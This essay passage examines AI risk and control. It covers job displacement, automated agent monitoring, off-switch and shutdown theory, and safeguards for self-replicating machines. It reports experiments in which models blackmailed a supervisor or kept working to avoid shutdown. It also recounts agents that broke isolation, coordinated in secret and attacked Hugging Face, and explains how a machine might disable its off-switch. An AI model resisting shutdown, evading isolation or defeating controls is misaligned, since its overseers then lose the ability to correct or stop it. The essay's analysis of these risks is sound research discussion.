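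*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path that ends with displaced workers unable to afford basic necessities. It also points out that no single AI system or event would be responsible. That makes the process hard to prevent by testing AI models one at a time, since each might be working as intended.

Displaced people would also be subservient if they had to arrange their lives around decisions that machines made and nobody could change.

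### Work and wages

Economists commonly answer the claim that machines will leave people with nothing to do by appealing to comparative advantage. According to this theory, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or carry out 50 inspections, and a person can write one report or carry out four inspections. In the time each takes to do an inspection, the machine could have written two reports, but the person only a quarter of one. It therefore makes sense for the person to inspect and the machine to write.

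The theory shows that the person will have work, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. The machine could do the person's four inspections in just under five minutes, so nobody will pay more for them than that machine time costs. If machine time costs $1,000 an hour, the person can earn up to $80 an hour. If it costs $1 an hour, the limit is 8 cents.

Wages therefore depend on whether machines stay scarce. Shortages of chips and electricity keep machine time expensive, and superautomation would make it cheap. Horses are an example of what can happen to workers then. They kept their comparative advantage in some kinds of hauling, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960 because their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

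People might keep an absolute advantage in some work, or customers might insist on a human being, as many would for a judge or a nurse. Anthropic considers research judgement one of the remaining human strengths, "for now". Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Taking this into account, Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, but jobs made up of long tasks are safer than a list of what Claude can attempt would suggest. That protection weakens as models learn to handle longer tasks.

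### Ownership and votes

Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote. If people owned the machines, they could live on the profits instead of wages. In *Peoples' Capitalism* (1976), Albus proposed a similar arrangement, in which a national fund would invest in automated industry and pay every citizen a dividend.

A dividend could prevent poverty without preserving citizens' influence. Suppose that automated companies grow by 20 per cent a year by reinvesting all their profits, while a citizen who owns shares earns the same return but spends half of it. After 20 years the citizen is nearly seven times as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen to less than a fifth of what it was. Economic power can often be used to gain political power, so the citizen could live comfortably and still lose political influence.

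Owners also rely on courts and police to enforce their property rights, so the argument depends on whether governments would keep serving people they did not need. Pensioners are evidence that governments might. Retired people supply little labour, yet American politicians are afraid to cut their benefits because pensioners vote in large numbers. But this doesn't show what would happen if the government needed hardly anybody, because pensioners live in a country that still needs workers and taxpayers, many of whom have retired parents or expect to retire themselves.

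Oil states are a closer comparison, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing people much. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government becomes richer than its taxpayers, although Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work. These cases give some support to the claim that people's influence depends on being needed, but only as a tendency. Supporters of the claim also have to explain why voters would not use their influence while they still had it.

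### Advisers that work for individuals

One possible answer is that voters might not understand what was happening, but AI could help with that too. A person with a capable and loyal AI adviser could find out what a new law would do, challenge a bank's decision or notice that a company was misleading its customers. Growing complexity is less of an obstacle to people who can get it explained, so it may not favour machines over people in the way Kaczynski assumed.

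Anthropic relies on this kind of help to supervise its own agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering work at any given time on its most-used internal platform, and Raj reports that an automatic monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. The monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Nobody could supervise 30,000 agents without automatic help, but the people in charge see only what the monitor selects, so they have to trust one AI system for their information about the others.

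Someone who follows an adviser's recommendations without being able to check them is in much the same position. Several independent advisers would help, because the user could compare their answers, although models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Advice on what to ask for also can't restore a redundant worker's bargaining power, because the employer still doesn't need that worker.

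### The pace of adoption

So far, most companies have little reason to fear that holding back on AI will put them at a competitive disadvantage. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and others of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If by productivity they meant output per worker, these forecasts imply that employment would fall by only about 0.6 per cent.

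The survey looked back over a period in which AI agents could do much less than they can now, and executives are not necessarily good forecasters. In about 15 months, Anthropic went from writing almost all its code by hand to writing less than a fifth of it by hand. But software companies are unusually easy to automate, because their work is already on computers and they can test the results quickly. Most companies have to deal with old equipment, regulations, and customers who dislike change.

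Public opposition can slow adoption too. Cunningham and colleagues report that local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The companies behind them evidently still needed people's consent, at least to build near their homes. Competition is much fiercer among the leading AI developers. Anthropic argues that if one laboratory paused alone, this would mainly change which company was in the lead.

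Slow adoption weakens any prediction that people will lose influence soon, but the argument does not specify when this would happen. It does assume that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stopped at the present level, machines would still take over some jobs, but institutions would continue to need people for the rest.

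### Unplugging the Social Security Administration

The last step of the argument is that people could not withdraw the machines when they wanted to. The NASA team asked whether society could "unplug" its computers, and an outage in July 2024 provides partial evidence. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Most of the affected organisations recovered within days because their technicians knew how to repair the computers.

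The team's other example, the Social Security Administration, now pays benefits to more than 70 million people. Its staff could not calculate and send all those payments by hand, so in that sense nobody can unplug its computers. But people can still change how the system works. In 1983, three years after the NASA team asked its question, Congress passed a law that gradually raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, and programmers altered the agency's computers to apply it.

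People would have much less control over pensions if AI systems calculated the benefits, drafted the rules and predicted the effects of every proposed reform, and no person understood the pension system well enough to check their work. Congress could still vote to raise the pension age, but its members would have to rely on the AI systems' predictions of what the change would do.

This could happen without any machine resisting, if the people who understood the old system retired and nobody trained replacements. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Freitas and Gilbreath similarly feared that automated abundance would make people complacent and leave them open to catastrophic damage if the system failed.

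Organisations can guard against this by keeping people who can do the work themselves and having them practise. Airline pilots, for example, train to fly by hand although the autopilot does most of the flying. But maintaining skills that people seldom use costs money, and regulators require airlines to do it. Without such a rule, a company that dismissed its experts would have lower costs than its competitors until something went wrong.

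## Whether the machines could be switched off

People may be unwilling to stop a machine they depend on. They may also be unable to stop one they don't want, because they notice the problem too late or because the machine prevents them.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In May 1960 he warned in *Science* that people might notice too late. His paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), rejected the common assumption that machines produce only what people have put into them, and that people can therefore always step in and change what the machines do. Many people had relied on this assumption to dismiss Butler's prediction.

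His counterexample was a program that played draughts. It compared the games it had won with those it had lost, and changed how much weight it gave to things like the number of pieces on each side. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM.

The designer of such a machine can no longer follow every step by which it reaches a decision. Wiener accepted that people might eventually work out the steps, but by then the machine might have finished its task. He imagined an automatic bottle factory whose owner can stop production but learns six months too late that he should have, and goes bankrupt. Wiener compared this kind of predicament to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disease in which patients' muscles work but they fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are.

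Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in effectively once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". His gravest example was a machine that learned from war games how to fight a push-button war. If the games' scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might destroy the country while winning under those rules.

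Something like the bottle factory happened in 2012, when new software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The staff were allowed to stop it, but they could not tell what was wrong, and one attempted repair made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, writing that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later attitude as "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears "largely unjustified". In a revised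 version, Samuel (1981) acknowledged that computers had become more complex, but still thought that their dangers were not those of an "independent will".

Samuel was surely right that his draughts program wanted nothing, but a machine can do harm without a will. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he programmed it to do. Samuel also conceded that a machine can derive subsidiary intentions from the ones people give it, and he may not have realised that one of these might be to keep running.

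### The unpluggability problem

By 1980 many people who distrusted computers reassured themselves that they could always pull the plug. The NASA team doubted this, partly because society depended on its computers. Freitas and Gilbreath also quote a 1977 warning that an intelligent machine might learn to stop people from unplugging it, as people learn to defend themselves against other people. The team called a machine that humans could not switch off "unpluggable".

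They first asked whether anyone could build an off-switch into a self-replicating machine that the machine could not get round, either by reprogramming or by rebuilding itself. They then turned the question about and looked for the simplest machine that could find and disable such a switch. They reached no firm conclusion, but thought it would need at least four abilities:

- Concept formation: the machine can arrive at ideas that nobody has given it, such as the idea that one of its parts exists to stop it.
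- Self-inspection: it can examine itself and find that part.
- Automatic programming: it can write new instructions for itself.
- Reconfiguration: it can alter its own hardware, which matters most if the switch is a physical one.

The team thought that a machine missing even one of these four probably could not work out how to avoid being switched off. They saw an urgent need for research into whether having all four would be enough.

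A self-replicating factory would need most of these abilities just to do its job. It would have to inspect and repair machines like itself, and the team expected that it might also need "primitive survival instincts" to run without supervision. A repair routine could undo a shutdown by mistake if it treated the disabled part as a fault and fixed it. A machine could therefore defeat its off-switch without any concept of one, so the list may be too demanding.

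Current AI agents have some of these abilities. They write programs well and can inspect and change much of the software on a computer they control, although no model can read its own weights and understand what they do. The NASA team had in mind a switch inside the machine, but the switches that matter for an AI program are mostly outside it, in the operating system, the power supply or the account that pays for the computer. A program that has copied itself elsewhere does not need to disable any of these to keep running. In Palisade's unattended chain, for example, switching off the machine in Canada would not have stopped the copies in Finland or India.

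### A reason to keep running

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. It would do so even without a fear of death, because it cannot win at chess while it is off. Staying on would help it achieve almost any other goal for the same reason.

Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If nothing else can go wrong and the robot can disable its switch without penalty, disabling it raises the chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent. The calculation is the same for a robot that has to weed a field or prove a theorem. This is one case of instrumental convergence, the theory that Boudry finds weak.

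The machine's reason to keep running might be weak, though. Disabling the switch could take longer than fetching the coffee, or alarm the owner so much that the coffee never gets fetched. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025) the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what agents with randomly chosen desires would do. He found a bias towards keeping options open, but no general bias towards self-preservation.

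Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a machine may have many goals at once. Staying on might help with one of them and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. A catastrophe would also set back most goals. Omohundro's argument is therefore weakest when people are trying to stop a machine from causing a catastrophe, which is when it matters most. Applying it then requires assuming that the machine cares little about human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh the disaster. Either assumption could be true, but Omohundro's reasoning does not establish them.

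Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, made the argument more exact in 2024. He considered an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Suppose the agent values continued running at 10 and shutdown at 2, and the chance of a press is 30 per cent if it does nothing, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent one and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. Doing nothing then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, compared with 9.2 for trying to prevent a press and 2.8 for trying to cause one, so the agent tries to prevent it. If it valued shutdown more than running, it would try to cause a press. Only an agent that values the two outcomes equally has no reason to interfere.

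Thornley proved that this holds for any agent that meets six conditions. Most are familiar requirements of consistent choice. Thorstad attacks the condition that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

Thorstad points out that nobody in this model has asked the agent to stop. A request would be evidence that continuing could do harm, and an agent that cared about people's wishes would also mind defying them. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The comparison is a little generous to machines, because people have bred dogs to obey.

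Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) tried to show how training could give an AI system a preference for avoiding shutdown. They assumed that training determines what the system finds rewarding only in situations it has already met, and that every set of rewards consistent with its training is equally likely. In a new situation, shutdown leads to one permanent state, but the system may be able to keep returning to any of many other states if it stays on. If there are nine such states, and future rewards count nearly as much as present ones, no more than about one in ten of the possible sets of rewards favours shutdown.

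Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats probably won't steal an unattended albino snake either, and AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases. This is a good reply to the theorem, though models sometimes generalise in ways their developers did not intend.

### The off-switch game

Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible. A slave-owner wants a slave clever enough to be useful, he wrote, but clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their Roman masters. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a machine that would combine the two. It aims at whatever its user wants but is uncertain what that is, which gives it a reason not to disable its off-switch.

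Suppose the machine is considering an action that is worth +2 to the user with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8.

The machine could instead propose the action and wait. A user who always knows whether the action is good will let it go ahead in the good cases and switch the machine off in the bad ones, which are then worth 0:

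0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2.

Waiting is better by 0.4, so a machine that disabled its switch would be working against its own aim.

Real users make mistakes. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × 2 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−1) × e = 1.2 − 1.6e.

When the user is wrong a quarter of the time, this comes to 0.8, and the machine gains nothing by waiting. If the user is wrong more often, the machine does better by acting without permission.

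Whether the machine defers also depends on how confident it is. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, it expects a payoff of 1.85 from acting at once and 1.9 from waiting for a faultless user. If the user errs more than one time in 39, acting at once becomes the better choice. An overconfident machine would stop deferring to people who knew better. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that a programmer's error in specifying what the machine might value can remove its incentive to obey shutdown commands altogether.

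Wiener's point about speed can go into the same calculation. If waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by more than 0.4, it is not worthwhile even when the user never makes mistakes. People make a similar trade-off when they let AI agents act without asking for approval each time.

The result also depends on the machine aiming to benefit the user. Wiener had told people to make sure of this, but the game does not show how.

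### How models have responded to shutdown

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. As Thorstad recounts, the emails showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each did this in 96 per cent of trials, and models from three other companies in about 80 per cent.

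The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use. Claude may also have been playing a part in what looked like a story. But it resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the trials where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was in a test. That difference is hard to explain if Claude was only playing along, although a model's statements are an uncertain guide to how it reached its decision.

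Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems, in a simpler experiment with no antagonist and no opportunity for blackmail. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

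When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when they added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task. It still resisted 2 per cent of the time when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

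Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused, because the shutdown could have looked like an obstacle to finishing their task. When the researchers told three leading models exactly how to comply, which was to go on requesting problems, all resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and install a more capable system, although a model trying to survive should have resisted more.

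Schlatter and colleagues found some evidence the other way. Models' resistance to shutdown varied with how strongly the instructions suggested that their survival was at stake. Models were also less likely to allow a shutdown when the order to do so was in the developer's standing instructions than when it came from the user. This is odd, because developers generally train models to give standing instructions more weight than the user's.

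The models' behavior varied so much with the wording that it is evidence against a fixed drive to survive. But Omohundro argues that trying to finish a task can lead a machine to avoid shutdown, so the explanation that the models were only trying to finish theirs is less reassuring than it sounds. The DeepMind result is more reassuring about the remedy, because clear instructions are easy to give.

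Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophes from this work. The models' resistance did no harm, the experiments used only one kind of task, and most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from Grok 4. The shutdown also depended on the model's cooperation, though the researchers could have ended the program from outside at any time. The experiments therefore measured a model's tendency to resist and revealed little about whether it could resist successfully.

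### Who stopped the machines in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers, with some of their safeguards reduced. It had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study that draws on OpenAI's report and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, describes how the agents found a way to communicate, set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They also got onto the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. METR and Redwood thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored them worked, rather than to steal the answers.

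Hugging Face's security team, working with its own AI agents, detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then OpenAI, much like Wiener's factory owner, could have stopped the agents but did not know it needed to.

The agents defeated the measures meant to isolate them and coordinated on a scale nobody had planned. But Perez does not describe any failed attempt to switch them off. The intrusion is strong evidence that a developer can lose track of its agents, but much weaker evidence that they would resist a shutdown. It also ended partly because the victim had a capable security team, which many organisations lack.

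A month earlier, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone almost immediately. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

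A company can switch off a model that runs on servers it controls. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic could not have recalled an open-weight model in the same way. Anthropic complied with the order but disputed it, because it thought the order should have come through a transparent legal process.

Even a simple switch that anyone may press doesn't help if nobody presses it. On 27 February a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

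Perez also had two language models from different companies classify some 1,400 incidents in which AI had done harm. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the usual obstacle to preventing economic, informational and social harms was that nobody had the authority or institutional means to order one. For physical harms and AI agents, the usual obstacle was that nobody had the technical ability to stop the system. The 80 per cent figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a system stopped in time may never do enough harm to be recorded.

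### Two reviews of the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February, before the summer's events. It concluded that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. It also reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a shutdown test less reassuring.

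In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) selected and graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three team members independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings were likely to hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

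Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", and they gave self-preservation the same grade. The grade means that some evidence supports the risk but has serious weaknesses. It is not an estimate of probability, so it does not mean that the risk is small. They gave autonomous replication the lower grade of "speculative" because the only two studies of it had conflicting results.

The two reviews seem to disagree about models' awareness of their own situation, which includes knowing when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues graded this "weakly implausible", partly because a model that answers questions about itself correctly may simply have memorised the answers. They admit that this grade is especially sensitive to their method and that more generous scoring could raise it to "weakly plausible".

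The review's search for studies also ended in August 2025, and it assessed only systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so it leaves out the Palisade copying experiments and the attack on Hugging Face. It excludes "passive loss of control", in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them. Its verdict therefore applies to machines that resist people, not to the gradual dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

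None of the 19 studies scored high on how well its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers can ever fix this for the most dangerous properties, because nobody could responsibly give a dangerous system a real chance to escape. Accidents happen under real conditions, but investigators cannot choose what they learn from them. After the July attack, investigators could read tens of thousands of the agents' messages but still had little evidence of how those agents would have responded to a shutdown.

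## Safeguards built into machines

Designers can build limits into a machine before anyone switches it on, so that safety depends less on people noticing a problem in time. Engineers proposed most of these limits for self-replicating machines that nobody had built, so they had little chance to test the limits. Developers now use some of the same ideas to protect AI models.

### Asimov's laws

The most famous safeguard is the set of three laws that Isaac Asimov gave his robots in the story *Runaround* (1942). A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm through inaction. It must obey people unless this would cause such harm, and it must protect itself unless this would mean harming or disobeying someone. Asimov got many of his plots from the ways the laws could fail. In *Runaround*, a robot on Mercury receives a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its makers have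 strengthened its self-protection because it was expensive, so it circles the pool at the distance where its drive to obey and its drive to protect itself balance.

Freitas and Gilbreath call the laws an excellent prescription of what is needed, "but not of how to accomplish it". A robot can't avoid harming people unless it can recognise harm. They compare a machine without common sense to a literal-minded bulldozer driver who, told to drive into the parking lot, does so even if it is full of cars. The NASA team thought that a robot would need common sense, intelligence and consciousness to obey the laws. Consciousness seems unnecessary, since a robot could avoid harm by predicting the effects of its actions.

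The team objected mainly that a machine able to reprogram itself might alter the laws, just as it might disable an off-switch. Engineers could put the laws in hardware that software cannot change, but a machine that repairs itself can also rewire itself. They could leave the laws out of the machine's stored description of itself, but Richard Laing had shown that a machine can work out its own structure by inspecting itself.

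This shows that a machine could remove its rules, but not that it would have a reason to. A machine that aimed to avoid harming people would have a reason to keep a rule against harming them. The team thought that people could teach machines right and wrong, and that machines would probably keep to a moral standard more faithfully than people do. AI developers now try something similar by training models to follow written principles. But training does not guarantee obedience. Grok 4 continued to resist shutdown after researchers had told it not to. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train the principles away.

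### Limits on a population of factories

The NASA team also proposed controls that work even if a machine doesn't understand harm. One is a counter in the copying instructions that goes down by one with each generation and stops the copying at zero. If the first factory's counter starts at ten and every factory makes two copies, the population stops growing at 2,047 factories.

The counter must also be copied correctly. Suppose that one copy in a million has a broken counter that never reaches zero. Ten generations produce 2,046 copies, so the chance of at least one such failure is about 0.2 per cent. Twenty generations produce about 2.1 million copies, and the chance rises to about 88 per cent. One failure is enough to defeat the safeguard, because the broken machine passes the fault on to all its descendants. Human cells have a similar counter in the caps on the ends of their chromosomes,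 which shorten as the cells divide. In most cancers, the cells keep dividing because they switch on an enzyme that rebuilds the caps.

The team next proposed a way to cut power remotely. A lunar factory would generate its power centrally and distribute it, unlike an animal, whose cells each produce their own energy. A signal from Earth could therefore shut down one factory, or all of them, by cutting the main power line. This would fail if the receiver broke or the factory rewired itself, and an enemy who learned the signal could use it for sabotage.

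A broken receiver matters less if the machine stops whenever it no longer receives a signal. Freitas and Merkle cite the rules of *BattleBots*, a televised contest between fighting robots, which require a robot's motors and weapons to lose power within one second after the transmitter stops sending. The disadvantage is that every lost connection stops the machine. This matters little in a contest, but a factory owner who loses a day's output to a faulty antenna has a reason to bypass the mechanism.

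The team also suggested that machines might respond to crowding by becoming infertile, stopping work, reporting to a central plant for disassembly, or even fighting and eating one another. Such a rule limits how densely machines can fill an area but not how far they can spread, because machines at the edge still have room. Even at one machine per square kilometre, the Earth's land could hold about 149 million. Selection would also favour any machine that did not follow the rule.

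Having machines consume other machines also creates problems. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore imagined self-copying barges that would harvest minerals from the sea. The physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that millions of them would collide and leave wrecks along the coast. Freitas and Gilbreath considered having other machines consume the wrecks, but this raised the questions of who owned a wreck and how a machine would detect that a barge no longer worked.

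A manufacturer could avoid these problems by selling factories that cannot copy themselves. The team called such a factory a "mule" because it would be infertile, lacking some software or process needed for replication. They expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that restored fertility, and doubted that any government or company could hold back the technology for long.

Kits that make sterile factories fertile would sell because fertility is so valuable. If fertile factories double in number every year, an owner who starts with one has 1,024 after ten years, while the owner of a sterile factory still has one. Missing software would be especially easy to replace, since one buyer could copy it for everyone else. Leaving out a part that is hard to make would be a better safeguard. Freitas and Merkle report that "terminator" genes, which were meant to stop genetically modified plants from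 spreading by making them infertile, had only limited success.

In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982), Georg von Tiesenhausen, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, worked out in more detail how a field of replicating factories might manage itself. In his design, a control system for the whole field would end growth once the field reached its planned capacity, and would reprogram any factory that had a copying error. The first factory would keep the supervisory program and give its copies only the instructions they needed for their own work. Each factory could dismantle its copying equipment once it had finished copying and use the parts for production.

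Dismantling the equipment would be a strong safeguard if the factory could not rebuild it. But von Tiesenhausen also wanted factories to be able to convert part of their production plant back if more growth was needed, which would let them replicate again. He was designing for reliability more than for safety. A factory's main requirement was to keep itself fully functional, and this would normally override any other. A remote power cut would conflict with that requirement unless the designers made an exception. He left open when and how people should be able to intervene.

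### Predator machines

The NASA team suggested building machines to destroy the replicators if people had already lost direct control of them. Some might attack one kind of machine, while a "universal destructor" could take apart any unfamiliar machine and store the parts. The team claimed that adding the same number of these predators each day could control an exponentially growing population if destruction was much faster than replication.

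Whether this is true depends on what limits the number of machines a predator destroys. Suppose first that kills rise with encounters, so a predator destroys twice as many replicators when there are twice as many to find. If r is the replicators' growth rate, a is the fraction of them that one predator destroys per day, and P is the number of predators, then the number of replicators, N, changes at the rate

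dN/dt = rN − aPN.

The replicator population N shrinks once the number of predators, P, exceeds r/a, however large N is. If the replicators double every day, their growth rate r is about 0.69. If each predator destroys one in a thousand of them per day, a is 0.001 and the threshold is 693 predators. A factory that makes 100 predators a day reaches that threshold in a week, so the team's claim holds in this case, although the replicators multiply about elevenfold in the meantime.

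But the claim can become true too late to be useful. If the factory makes only 10 predators a day, it takes 69 days to reach the threshold, and by then each original replicator has about 27 billion descendants. The model also assumes that a predator can destroy one in a thousand replicators every day, no matter how many there are. At that point, each predator would have to destroy about 27 million a day for each original replicator.

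Real predators need time to catch and dismantle each machine. Suppose each predator can destroy at most 10 a day. A thousand predators can destroy at most 10,000 a day, enough to offset the growth of about 14,400 replicators (10,000 ÷ 0.693). If there are more replicators than that, their population grows despite the predators, which fall further behind every day.

Adding 100 of these predators a day, starting from zero, can wipe out the replicators only if there are fewer than about 2,080 replicators at the start, assuming each predator always destroys 10 a day. Since the replicators double every day, even a day's delay could decide the outcome. The team's condition is therefore not sufficient, because predators that destroy machines ten times as fast as a replicator copies itself can still fail.

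Predators that copied themselves could keep up with the replicators, but they would be another population to control, as the team recognised. A similar problem arose on the internet in August 2003, when an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm and installed the Microsoft update that blocked it. Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted the networks of Air Canada and the US Navy and Marine Corps, but its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

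### Machines that cannot work alone

All of these controls either stop a machine that can copy itself independently or remove an ability it once had. Designers could instead build machines that never have this independence. Freitas and Merkle explain that such a machine is safe because people can physically separate it from something it needs, such as its instructions or a vital part.

In the broadcast architecture, replicating machines hold no instructions of their own and stop when an outside transmitter stops. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, developed the idea for molecular machines in 1992. In his design, one large, ordinary computer would work out every movement and broadcast simple commands, such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left, to vast numbers of tiny constructors. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Merkle calls the constructors "gutless wonders" because they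 could barely receive and carry out a command.

Living cells work in much the same way. The nucleus stores the DNA and sends out RNA copies of its instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. A ribosome doesn't contain the plan for a cell, so it can't make one by itself. The design also has economic advantages. Freitas and Merkle point out that the part that has to copy itself is smaller and simpler, and that its operators can quickly switch it to making something else.

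The broadcast architecture also makes it hard for the machines to evolve. A constructor may have a faulty arm, but it holds no blueprint that could pass the fault on, and the next constructor gets its instructions from the same transmitter. Deliberate misuse is a greater danger. Someone could build another transmitter or give the constructors a memory, and whoever took over the original transmitter would control every machine that received its instructions. Encrypting the commands would make this harder, but it would not help if the legitimate operator wanted to build something harmful, just as a lock on a nuclear weapon doesn't restrain a government that has the code.

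Owners would also have a commercial reason to weaken the design. Merkle's first version gave each machine enough memory to keep working until the next broadcast. Each increase in memory might look like a sensible improvement in reliability, because production could continue through a longer interruption. But machines with enough memory to hold the whole program could run without any transmitter.

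The same principle works for materials. The lunar factory would have imported its "vitamin parts" because they were hard to make, but designers can also make a machine depend on such a part deliberately. If people supply 100 of these parts a week and every new machine needs one, the population can grow by at most 100 machines a week, however many machines are doing the copying, so growth is linear instead of exponential. Freitas and Merkle describe a plan for one tiny robotic arm to build another, then for the two to build two more, and so on. The arms would need ready-made parts, power and control signals from outside, so the plan combines both kinds of dependence.

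Biologists have tested dependence on a supplied substance in living replicators. Bacteria that cannot make a particular nutrient can sometimes find it in their surroundings or regain the ability to make it through mutation. In 2015 Farren Isaacs's group at Yale University reported in *Nature* that they had altered *E. coli* so that several essential genes worked only if the bacteria received an amino acid that does not exist in nature. The group tested about 100 billion cells without it and found none that had escaped this dependence. This is good evidence that designers can build a dependence that evolution rarely breaks, though the experiment lasted only weeks and nobody was trying to help the bacteria escape.

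Withholding a part that a replicator needs is a much weaker control if people also make that part for other purposes. An artificial amino acid has few other uses, but a replicator that needed an ordinary computer chip could buy or steal one almost anywhere.

### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, held a workshop in Monterey, California, to write safety rules for molecular machines. Drexler and Merkle took part. According to Freitas and Merkle, who both helped with later drafts, the resulting guidelines state that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". They recommend broadcast instructions, artificial vitamins, termination dates, and records for tracing each replicator's origin.

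The guidelines also recommend encrypting any blueprint that a machine carries, so that a copying error scrambles the whole plan instead of changing one detail. A machine with a scrambled blueprint would have no working offspring, so the machines could not evolve by natural selection. But with some common encryption methods, a wrong bit in the encrypted file produces only one wrong bit in the decrypted plan, so designers would have to choose a method that spreads the error or add a checksum.

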